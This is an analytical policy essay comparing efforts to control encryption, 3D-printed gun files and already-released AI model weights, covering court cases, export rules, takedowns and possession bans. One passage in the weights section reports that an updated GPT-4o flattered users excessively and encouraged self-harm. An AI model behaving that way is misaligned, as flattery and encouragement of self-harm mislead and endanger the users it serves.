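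Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein in August 1997 and barred the government from prosecuting him, according to EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the majority called the rules a prepublication licensing scheme. The main faults, according to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, were officials' boundless discretion and the lack of any guarantee of a prompt decision or judicial review.

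According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the court stressed that not all software is expression, and a licensing system with strict deadlines and clear criteria might have survived. One of the two judges in the majority saw merit in the dissent's view that source code is often not expressive.

In September the Ninth Circuit (1999) withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and Patel dismissed the rest of the case in 2003. In April 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. But it did not decide whether the export rules violated that protection, so no appeals court ruling that struck down the encryption controls remains in force.

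### Counting the products abroad

Even a complete halt to American exports would have left foreign products on sale. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had been counting them since 1993 and had found 450 by the time it briefed the National Research Council's committee. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the survey in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They posted requests for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, wrote to people who might know of products, and searched trade magazines and the web.

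Researchers found 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers that allowed longer keys than DES. Britain made the most products, followed by Germany and Canada, and 512 foreign companies made or distributed them.

An industry group that wanted looser controls helped pay for the survey, and two of the survey's five authors worked for Network Associates, which owned PGP by then. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the survey's conclusion that foreign products were as good as American ones. Its count of products is easier to trust because its appendix lists every one.

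A long list of products does not show that many people used them or that they worked well. Trusted Information Systems had obtained fewer than 10% of the 800 or more foreign and American products in an earlier edition of the list, and knew the rest from brochures. The National Research Council examined some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious flaws. One British product, for example, accepted a one-character key. American products were not clearly better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography opened "protected" files from four of eight popular American programs in less than two hours.

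The committee thought hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download encryption software. But a separate program was inconvenient, so most people would encrypt only if the feature was built into software they already used. American companies dominated the market for such software, and foreign companies had not filled the gap the controls created. The controls were therefore much more effective at keeping strong encryption out of ordinary office software than at keeping it from people who sought it out.

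### Clipper and the offer of a readable substitute

In April 1993 the White House proposed a substitute. The Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, but the government would keep a way to read them. This arrangement is called key escrow, and according to the National Research Council it was meant to work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent secret key, splits that key in two and deposits the halves with two government departments.
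2. For each call, the phones agree on a temporary session key.
3. The chip encrypts the session key with its own permanent key and sends the result along with the call, together with its serial number.
4. Police with a court order read the serial number, collect both halves of the permanent key, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

Officials thought that doing nothing would make wiretaps useless and that weak encryption would expose businesses to spies. They hoped the Clipper chip, which combined strong encryption with key escrow, would satisfy most buyers and shrink the market for encryption that police could not read. Denning (1994) set out the police case for such a system in *Encryption and Law Enforcement*. Most telephone calls at the time were unencrypted, so a Clipper phone would have given most callers more privacy.

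*Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, records comments from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them opposed to the standard. EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of these comments, so they were not a random sample of public opinion. The objections were still sensible, because the cipher was secret, so outsiders could not inspect it, and officials had not yet said who would hold the keys. Two hundred individuals wanted a guarantee that the government would not go on to ban other encryption. NIST replied that the standard was voluntary and that the government would not propose such a ban.

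Twenty individuals and one industry organisation pointed out that, because the scheme was voluntary, criminals were unlikely to choose a phone that the police could tap. NIST answered that widespread use would make strong encryption cheap and available to everyone, but this did not explain why a criminal would buy such a phone. The design also depended on keeping the cipher secret, because a company that knew it could make compatible devices without escrow. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the escrow feature by sending false key information, while keeping the strong encryption.

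By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephones. Only some contained the Clipper chip, and the model that used only that chip for encryption went mainly to government customers. AT&T did not advertise the chip in its sales literature. Foreign governments had no reason to buy a phone when the US government held the keys to decrypt its calls.

CFC refrigerators disappeared because new ones kept food just as cold, but Clipper gave the government an advantage while creating a risk for buyers, who could get PGP free. Officials then tried to make escrow more attractive to companies. In 1995 they offered easier exports for software with 64-bit keys if it had escrow. In late 1996 they moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports for two years if companies planned products with key recovery, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption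 Technology*. These offers applied only to new products, so anyone who already had PGP could keep using it.

### The relaxation of January 2000

On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its encryption export rules. Companies could sell retail products of any key length to most countries after a technical review. Programmers could put free source code online if they told the department where it was, a concession that foreshadowed the treatment of published AI model weights. Diffie and Landau (2000) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that industry regarded the change as a victory after a long struggle.

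By then the government was under pressure. The rehearing in Bernstein was pending, and a Senate bill would have freed exports wherever foreign products were equally strong. Companies could also point to lost business. Brokat, a German company, won half the European market for internet banking software after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the controls the government kept: review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption sold to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products* complained that companies would need lawyers to understand the definitions. Muffett's *The PGPi scanning project* quotes the cryptographer Ian Grigg, who called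 the change "a tactical withdrawal" rather than a defeat. Grigg has a point, because the government gave up its controls on free software, which it could not enforce, and kept some over companies and their sales to foreign states.

### Years gained and security lost

Defenders of the controls argued that the policy had delayed the spread of encryption. In 1996 they could show that few foreign businesses used it and that agencies could read much of the traffic they intercepted. The National Research Council agreed that the controls had significantly delayed the use of encryption abroad. But it noted that Americans rarely used encryption either, although they could buy it freely, so lack of interest was probably part of the explanation. The controls also had little effect on major powers, which designed their own ciphers.

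The slow spread of encryption after 2000 supports the committee's caution. Most web pages still reached their readers unencrypted until around 2017, and e-mail encryption never became common, which suggests that export rules had not been the main obstacle. The agencies probably gained some years of readable traffic from the controls, but they gained many more because encryption was costly and inconvenient.

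Critics said the controls mainly hurt lawful users. Walker (1994), the president of Trusted Information Systems, told Congress that their only effects were to expose Americans to industrial espionage and put American companies at a disadvantage. Wolfe, in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the controls "futile" because strong products were easy to get abroad.

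Walker's claim about espionage was at least partly right. Companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product, so they often sold the one with weak encryption everywhere. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser with strong encryption in American shops, and let anyone download a weaker 40-bit version. Downloading was easier, so more Americans used the weak version, although they could legally use the strong one.

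The weak ciphers also remained available after the rules ended. Exportable software could use keys of no more than 512 bits when two computers used public-key methods to agree on a session key. These methods need much longer keys than ordinary ciphers for the same protection. After 2000, many website operators left the "export-grade" options switched on, mostly to stay compatible with old browsers.

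In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection could change a browser's request so that the website offered a 512-bit key. Many modern browsers accepted this key because of a bug. The attacker could then work out the private key with about $100 of rented computing power and read the traffic. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, had a vulnerable website. In May researchers described a related attack, Logjam, which affected about 8% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular.

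The weak options existed only because the government had required them for export. Browser makers and website operators share the blame because they could have removed the options at any time after January 2000, and FREAK also depended on a programming mistake. The policy therefore created its own legacy stock of weak encryption on millions of lawful users' computers, while PGP users were unaffected.

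### From controlling copies to controlling services

After 2000, governments concentrated on the companies that carry and store messages. A 1994 American law already required telephone companies to make their networks easy to tap, though they had to decrypt a customer's messages only if they had supplied the encryption and held the key. Officials later extended the law to broadband and internet telephony. Investigators with a warrant could also ask an e-mail provider for messages it stored in readable form. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA collected data from large American internet companies and worked to weaken commercial encryption products.

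Governments could also get messages from the devices themselves, because a message has to be readable on the recipient's screen. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after an outside company got into the phone. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and read its users' messages as they were sent. Britain and Australia passed laws that let officials order companies to help them get access.

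The dispute in 2025 was still about services. In January the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British customers. American officials said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but press reports in October described a new order limited to British users. In June the European Commission announced plans for a 2026 technology roadmap on encryption, to find ways for police to read data lawfully. Orders like Britain's affect everyone who relies on a company's built-in protection, but they do not stop a British user from encrypting a file with free software before uploading it.

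## Published computer files for printed guns

Unlike PGP, which anyone with a copy could run on an ordinary computer, a design file for a gun is useless until somebody makes the gun. That usually takes a 3D printer, which builds objects layer by layer, and often some metal parts. American officials spent most of the 2010s trying to control the files and achieved little. In 2022 they turned to kits of gun parts, and in 2026 New York and California passed laws aimed at the printers.

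### The 2013 release

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published free files for a working pistol made almost entirely on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department wrote to tell Wilson to take the files down while it decided whether he needed an export licence. It argued that posting files foreigners could download might amount to exporting weapons data without a licence, under the export rules that had once covered PGP. Wilson complied, but the group said people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days.

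This takedown stopped one publisher but did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. If only one downloader in a thousand was willing to repost the files, there were 100 new sources, and officials would have needed a separate order for each, often from a foreign government. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis written for state senators, describes the 2013 design as widely available online and notes that later designs are much better.

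Nobody seems to have measured whether takedowns reduce access. That would require knowing how many people look for a file, find a working copy and print it, and nobody records those numbers. Removal probably puts off some casual searchers. According to TechRadar's *3D printed weapon templates have gone mainstream*, one of the largest sites for sharing printable designs now uses automation to block weapon uploads. This may keep a teenager browsing for toys from coming across a gun design, but it will hardly stop anyone who is looking for one.

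### Eleven years in court

Defense Distributed sued the State Department in April 2015. Like Daniel Bernstein in the encryption case, it argued that officials were demanding approval before publication. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the rules while the case went on, and avoided deciding whether the files were protected speech. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the company distribute its files. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a law journal article, reports that a State Department spokesman later said the government settled because the Justice Department expected to lose on free-speech grounds, which is a little surprising because the government had won each round up to then.

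A group of states led by Washington sued to block the settlement. On 31 July 2018, the day before the company planned to put the files online, a federal judge in Seattle ordered the government not to allow it. He struck down the exemption in 2019. The Trump administration then moved most civilian guns, and the data for making them, from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's. The judge also blocked this change for gun files, but an appeals court overruled him in April 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The Commerce rules that then took effect require a licence to post a file online if a machine can use it directly to make a gun or its frame. Yet federal law lets most people who may own a gun make one at home for their own use.

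State laws go further. Since 2018, New Jersey has prohibited distributing these files to residents who are not licensed gun makers. Defense Distributed challenged the law, and on 12 February 2026 the regional federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of its suit. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the court reasoned that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but because code also performs functions, a plaintiff has to show that its code expresses ideas. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the company had not given the judges enough facts to show that. Wilson told Courthouse News that he rejected this description of his case.

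Knapp's *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026) reported that the court refused a rehearing in April. The company then petitioned the Supreme Court. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* rightly points out that the ruling is narrower than a finding that all gun files lack protection. A publisher with a better-drafted complaint might still win. But a federal court in Florida has already followed the Third Circuit's reasoning in a case about California's law, which lets officials sue people who knowingly distribute gun files to unlicensed Californians.

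New York went furthest in May 2026. Its new law also makes unlawful possession of the files a crime, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, a trade-press report. This covers the copies people already hold, but police cannot see what is on a private hard drive. They will mostly find gun files while searching a suspect's home for another reason, so the offence will probably add charges to existing cases more often than it removes copies from circulation.

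### What police recover

American police sent ATF 1,629 suspected privately made firearms in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, about 5% of all the guns they submitted that year. Privately made firearms, often called ghost guns, are made by someone other than a licensed manufacturer and usually have no serial number. Most of the growth came by 2022, and the number of these guns submitted rose by only 1% in 2023.

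These figures are a poor measure of how common printed guns are. Many of the homemade guns that police first noticed came from kits, which buyers assembled from commercially made parts without printing anything. The total also includes conversion devices. Subtracting ATF's separate count of these leaves a total that fell from about 24,300 in 2022 to 21,700 in 2023, though the size of that fall is uncertain because ATF's tables disagree about the number of devices. ATF did not improve the way it records printed guns until August 2024. As with conversion devices, it attributes part of the long rise to police getting better at recognising homemade guns. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* also warns that traced guns are not a random sample of the guns criminals use.

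In California, which has a longer series, police recovered three ghost guns in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, when they made up 18.5% of reported crime guns. By 2023 the number had fallen by 23%. In 2022 the state began regulating unfinished gun frames like complete guns, and ATF extended federal gun rules to many kits, a change the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. The timing suggests that controlling kits helped, although recoveries peaked around the start of 2022, slightly before either change took effect. The files can't explain the decline, because they stayed online throughout.

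Printed guns may meanwhile have become more common. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety cites a figure from Everytown that recoveries rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, though the starting number may have been very small. *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, a Columbia University paper, reports that New York City police seized about 100 printed guns in 2019 and more than 600 in 2022. A New York legislator used almost the same figures in a 2023 memo just before discussing ghost guns in general, so they may include some kit guns. Still, a rise in printed guns would be consistent with a fall in kit guns, since people who can no longer buy a kit have more reason to print a gun. New York's law should produce better figures, because police must now report printed guns to the state.

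### From the files to the printers

The number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from an estimated 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026), and some cost only a few hundred dollars. In January 2025 a New York bill proposed criminal-record checks on people buying printers that can make gun parts. Tom's Hardware's *New York proposes background checks for 3D printer purchases* reports that the state would have had 15 days to complete each check, and that a similar bill failed to get out of committee in 2023.

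The law New York passed regulates 3D printers rather than their buyers. *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* explains that software must compare each design with a database of known gun parts before printing and refuse any that is too similar. An expert panel will recommend standards, and the requirement is due to begin in 2029, but the state can postpone it if the panel finds that the technology isn't ready.

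California's version became much weaker on its way through the legislature. A draft from June 2026 would have made manufacturers certify their printers, banned the sale of other models from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns. The law as enacted in September depends on ASTM International, a private standards body. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) sets out the procedure:

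1. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice checks every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology.
2. If it has, the department has 24 months to issue its own guidance or regulations, and sellers may then offer only printers that meet the standard.
3. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

The rules could therefore arrive as late as mid-2031, or never. They also exempt printers that people already own, according to *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026), which mentions similar proposals in Colorado and Washington. The printer laws thus create their own legacy stock. Making guns does not use up a printer, and an owner can repair it for years. If buyers dislike the blocking software, older machines may become more valuable, as old cars do when new ones have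 to meet stricter standards.

### The case for blocking and the case against

Supporters argue that existing laws punish people after they have made a gun, while a printer that blocks the job prevents them from making it. Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that many of the people caught are teenagers too young to buy the guns they print. In February 2026, investigators arrested a teenager in San Jose with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. A beginner like this may give up when an ordinary printer blocks the job, even if an expert would not. I think it would be wrong to dismiss beginners, because most safety devices work by stopping careless or unskilled people.

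Opponents include gun owners' groups, civil-liberties organisations, repair advocates and several aerospace firms. On practical grounds, they complain that the software will block harmless objects and miss gun parts. Mechanical parts often resemble one another, as 3D Printing Industry points out, so a printer may refuse a bracket, toy or film prop. A determined user can get around the software by altering a design, modifying the printer or building one from common components. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *3D Printer Surveillance*, compares such software to copy protection, which is also meant to stop a general-purpose machine from doing one thing.

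Lawful users would bear most of the burden. Opponents of the California bill expect that printers will lack the computing power to do the comparison themselves and will have to send every job to the manufacturer, which could then see what its customers make. EFF adds that New York's law exposes people to liability for reselling an old printer. Supporters have not adequately answered the privacy objection, though a standard requiring the check to run on the user's own computer would address much of it.

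### What the tests found

Computer programs have been able to recognise gun shapes for some time. Li, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, trained a program on 61,340 small images of guns and other objects, and it classified 98.16% correctly. The Columbia University test is closer to what the laws require. The team made thousands of disguised copies of 28 designs for one type of part, a conversion device for pistols, and compared four detectors on about 4,000 of these copies and 1,000 harmless shapes. Each detector received a score, where 1 means it separated the two groups perfectly and 0.5 means it did no better than chance.

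| Detector | Score | Time per file |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical description of the shape | 1.0000 | 107 milliseconds |
| AI model using images from several angles | 0.9989 | 119 milliseconds |
| AI model using points on the surface | 0.9938 | 46 milliseconds |
| Exact match with a known file | 0.50 | 1 millisecond |

The best detector missed two of the disguised parts and raised no false alarms on the 1,000 harmless shapes, but that sample is too small to establish a very low false alarm rate. If the true rate were 0.3%, a test of this size would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). If 3 million printers each ran 100 jobs a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 900,000 wrongly refused jobs a year, and the team's target of 0.01% would mean 30,000.

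All the disguised parts also came from the same 28 designs, and the team acknowledges that its detectors would miss a new design. Its conclusion that "the technology is there" holds for recognising known designs when the software has the complete file. The test did not cover printers whose owners had removed the software. Blocking therefore looks like a feasible obstacle for beginners but a weak one for anyone prepared to modify the printer.

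### Files and working guns

The number of new printed guns depends on much more than the number of files:

new printed guns = people with the file × share who try to print × working guns per person who tries

After mass downloading in 2013, no government could control the first term, but the other two stayed low for years. California police recovered only three ghost guns of any kind in 2013. Printing a complete gun at home is still fairly difficult, according to Tom's Hardware, and Americans have easier and cheaper ways to get one. Cheaper printers and better designs raise the second and third terms, while licensing rules, arrests and perhaps blocking software lower them.

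A printed gun is also an ordinary object that can break and that police can seize. In San Jose, investigators took 27 guns out of circulation and interrupted the supply of new ones by seizing the two printers. Deleting the teenager's files alone would have achieved neither, because the guns would still have worked and he could have downloaded the files again.

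## Laws and takedowns for AI model weights already released

Model weights are easier to use than a gun design because a suitable computer can run the file directly and nobody has to build anything. Governments have tried or proposed several of the older strategies on released weights, including grandfathering, export controls and bans on possession. Such laws can change what companies and websites do with a model, but they give governments no practical way to remove the copies on private computers.

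### Why release is so hard to reverse

Bengio and colleagues call the release of weights irreversible because nobody can withdraw all the copies. Hugging Face and GitHub, two of the main sites where developers publish models, can delete the files they host, which hinders many casual users with bad intentions. But a determined person can still get the model if somebody has saved it or posted it elsewhere. A company that hosts a closed model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but developers can't correct downloaded copies, which are only fixed if their owners choose to replace them.

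*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. The number of people with a copy is probably much smaller, since one company's servers may download the same files repeatedly. But if 1% of one month's downloads became lasting private copies, there would be 30,000 of them, with a negligible chance of removing them all.

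A takedown can still reduce the number of new copies people make. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that nobody can roll back a release, but that halting downloads should slow the model's spread. Slowing the spread is useful if the aim is to keep a model from most people rather than from everyone.

### What happened to LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5

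In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later somebody posted a link to a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so no single website could delete the weights. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, including GitHub, but the torrent kept working. Programmers soon had the smallest version running on an ordinary laptop.

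Meta's licence affected people who wanted to stay within the law. Some university groups that had improved LLaMA published only the differences between their version and the original, so that users would have to get the original from Meta. Anyone who had used the torrent could combine the two without asking Meta. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially, so it had little reason to pursue the old copies.

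Runway, a company that had helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, voluntarily deleted the model from its Hugging Face page in August 2024 without publicly explaining why. Researchers at Stanford had reported the previous December that the training data for such models included links to child abuse images, and had urged websites to stop distributing versions without safety measures where feasible. The deletion broke programs that fetched the model automatically from Runway's page. Users soon put a copy on another page of the same site, which the model's licence allowed, and changed the address in their programs.

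Nobody counted how many people gave up looking for a copy after these two takedowns. Still, the cases suggest that removal works poorly once a model is popular, since people could find another copy within days or weeks, whether or not the licence permitted copying. According to Casper and colleagues, modified versions of open image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images.

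Licence terms that forbid certain uses are no more reliable. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who modify a model and upload the result do not always carry over the original restrictions. A later user may therefore break a condition without having seen it.

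### Grandfathering under the EU's AI Act

The European Union gave existing models extra time rather than a permanent exemption. Its AI Act began imposing duties on providers of new general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers whose models were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. By contrast, the owner of an American machine gun registered before the 1986 cut-off can keep it indefinitely.

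The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left this deadline unchanged, as *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended text, confirms. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Those systems also get more generous grandfathering. *Article 111 AI systems already placed on the market* explains that a high-risk system already in use comes under the new rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

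The cut-off date is harder to apply to models than to guns because people can build new models out of old ones. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, covers two simple cases. If the original and the modified version both reached the market before August 2025, both have until 2027 to comply, and if both arrived later, neither gets extra time. A new modification of an old model is harder to settle. Tse and colleagues note that under EU guidance, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that substantially rebuilds a grandfathered model may therefore take on a provider's duties.

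The developer of an old open model can meet many of its EU duties without doing anything to copies already downloaded. The basic duties concern transparency and copyright, and the European Commission has published a template for summarising the training data, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. For the riskiest models, the EU also expects providers to run tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A developer can retest an old model and warn users about what it finds, but protecting the weights from theft makes little sense when anyone may download them.

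According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on clear documentation, because they cannot easily monitor an open model afterwards. This is sensible for new models, but safeguards before release come too late for a model that people downloaded in 2024. The 2027 deadline will probably improve public knowledge of old models much more than it changes the models themselves. It binds providers, so a hobbyist who only runs an old copy at home does not have to do anything.

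### The American export exemption for published weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first American export rule to cover model weights. It generally required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Weights that a developer had already published were exempt. The department judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks.

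The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. Officials reasoned that nobody who wanted to misuse a model would steal a closed one when a better one was free. The exemption would therefore have grown as open models improved. Suppose the best open model scored 70 on some measure of ability and three closed models scored 65, 75 and 85. The rule could cover only the closed models that scored 75 and 85. A new open model that scored 80 would have exempted the one at 75 as well, without any government decision.

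In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, so nobody can say how well it would have worked. The exemption for weights already released was realistic, since foreigners had their own copies and the United States could not get them back by requiring a licence. The government had made a similar concession for free encryption software in 2000, but only after years of trying to control it.

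A future rule might require permission to publish weights. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* records the argument that the First Amendment protects weights as it protects some source code. Weights have a weaker claim to protection than Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, because no one can learn the author's ideas by reading billions of numbers. The 2026 ruling against Defense Distributed, which required a publisher of gun files to show that its code was expressive, would be another obstacle to that claim. NTIA also warns that the risk would remain if one country restricted weights but other countries with capable developers did not.

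### Bans on possession and import

Britain has gone further and passed a law against possessing certain models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers any program, file or service made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. Making, possessing or supplying one will carry up to five years in prison. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the official statute database still listed section 72 as not in force in late July.

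The offence depends on why somebody made or adapted the model. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers. An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 should therefore remain legal, while a version trained to produce such images will not. The ban covers only a small, specialised part of the stock, and that part has practically no lawful users. This makes it much easier to defend than a ban on a general model that thousands of companies use.

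The law has no exemption for models that people acquired before it takes effect, and offers no compensation. The delay before it takes effect is an informal amnesty, because anyone who deletes a model by then will not break the new law. After that, a person who receives such a model without asking for it has a defence if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another defence covers people who did not know what they had and had no reason to suspect it.

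Britain had already banned the images themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before. It also found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The new offence will let police charge someone who sells or keeps such a model even if they find no images.

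The models will be hard to find. The same Act lets border officers make a suspect unlock a phone or laptop, but their quick scan checks for known abuse images, not models. Police will mostly find models while searching a device for another reason, as with gun files under New York's possession ban. Sellers are easier to catch because they have to advertise.

Websites will have a much stronger reason to act on a request to take down an illegal model than on a complaint about a broken licence. A website that did not know it was storing an illegal model is protected only if it removes the file promptly once it finds out. Managers can also be personally liable if their company commits the offence with their consent.

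In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a broader ban in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with its open R1 model. His bill would have prohibited importing AI technology developed in China. Critics said this would make it a crime to download DeepSeek's models, with up to 20 years in prison for deliberate offences. Congress did not pass the bill that year.

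An import ban limits copies coming from abroad but does not clearly cover those already in the country. An American who copied R1 from a colleague's computer in Ohio would not be importing anything. To reach existing copies, Congress would have to ban possession or use, and R1 has many lawful users. Proposals to restrict Chinese models returned in 2026. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for the alleged use of American models' answers to train Chinese ones. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights.

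### Why the state cannot buy the copies back

A buyback works only if the owner no longer has the item afterwards. Someone who sells the state a copy of a model can keep an identical one. There is also no workable price, because a new copy of a file costs almost nothing. If the state paid $100 a copy, one person could make 1,000 copies and claim $100,000. Paying each person only once would limit this fraud but encourage people to download the model just to collect the money.

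Paying for proof of deletion would not solve the problem. An inspector can verify that an owner has wiped a disk, but not that the owner has no other copy on a memory stick or a server abroad. So deleting a file in front of inspectors, unlike destroying a chemical shell, may not reduce the stock at all.

People who pay thieves to delete stolen data face the same difficulty. PowerSchool, which stores school records, paid a hacker after a theft in December 2024 and received a video that appeared to show the data being deleted. In May 2025 somebody used the same data to extort money from school districts. A thief has more reason to lie than an ordinary owner of a model, but the state would be just as unable to check whether the owner had deleted every copy.

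Deletion orders are more useful against a company that has not released its model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The statement did not prove the deletion, but the Commission knew who had the weights because Everalbum had not published them. The company's managers could also have been prosecuted for a false statement if an employee reported it.

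### Amnesties and registers for lawful companies

An amnesty could work for similar reasons if a government banned a model that companies were already using. The government could give them six months to report where they had installed the model, delete it and switch to another. A company with many offices and suppliers might need that long just to find all its copies. Without protection from prosecution, its lawyers might advise it not to search thoroughly. As with guns, the amnesty should cover only possession.

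A register could let some organisations keep a banned model for a good reason. The British Act similarly lets ministers permit suitable organisations to possess otherwise illegal image generators to test what they can do. Security researchers may also need a dangerous model to build defences against it. The state could require each approved holder to name the people with access, keep the files on certain machines and report any leak.

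Such a register would differ from the closed registry of American machine guns, which limits the number of lawful guns because an owner can't turn one registered gun into two. Holders can copy a model, so counting copies would mean little, and the state would have to register the holders and the permitted uses instead. The register would not show how many unregistered copies existed, but a company found with the model and without permission would have no excuse.

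### Firms, hobbyists and criminals

Large firms would probably obey a ban even if the state rarely checked. They have auditors, insurers and customers who ask about legal risks, and any of their employees could report them. They also need support and regular updates, which an illegal model would lack. A ban could therefore end most commercial use of a model within months, without the state searching any private computers.

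Hobbyists are harder to predict. Many download whatever is popular and would stop if the model disappeared from the usual sites. Others collect models, distrust the government or believe they have a right to keep what they downloaded legally. A ban could make a model more attractive to this group. Philip Zimmermann thinks the investigation of his program, PGP, had that effect.

Criminals have little reason to obey a ban on possessing a model. A fraudster who uses one to write false messages already risks prison, and a possession charge adds little to that risk unless the penalty is severe. Some less skilled criminals would fail to find a model that had vanished from public sites, but they can get help. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, and point out that one capable team can prepare a dangerous version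 and republish it for everyone else. A takedown that stops nearly all beginners today may therefore stop far fewer after a single upload. Hosts' time is probably better spent watching for such uploads than chasing every copy of the original.

### Open release and the fairness of retrospective bans

Defenders of open release have a strong case for most models. Universities and small companies can rarely afford to train a leading model, so they can study or adapt one only if somebody shares it. Bengio and colleagues mention models adapted for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers to keep patients' records off outside companies' servers. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open model, and that defenders can adapt it to look for security flaws without depending on a few large companies.

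A retrospective ban would take these benefits away from people who had done nothing wrong. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. The objection resembles the complaint that gun buybacks disarm only the law-abiding.

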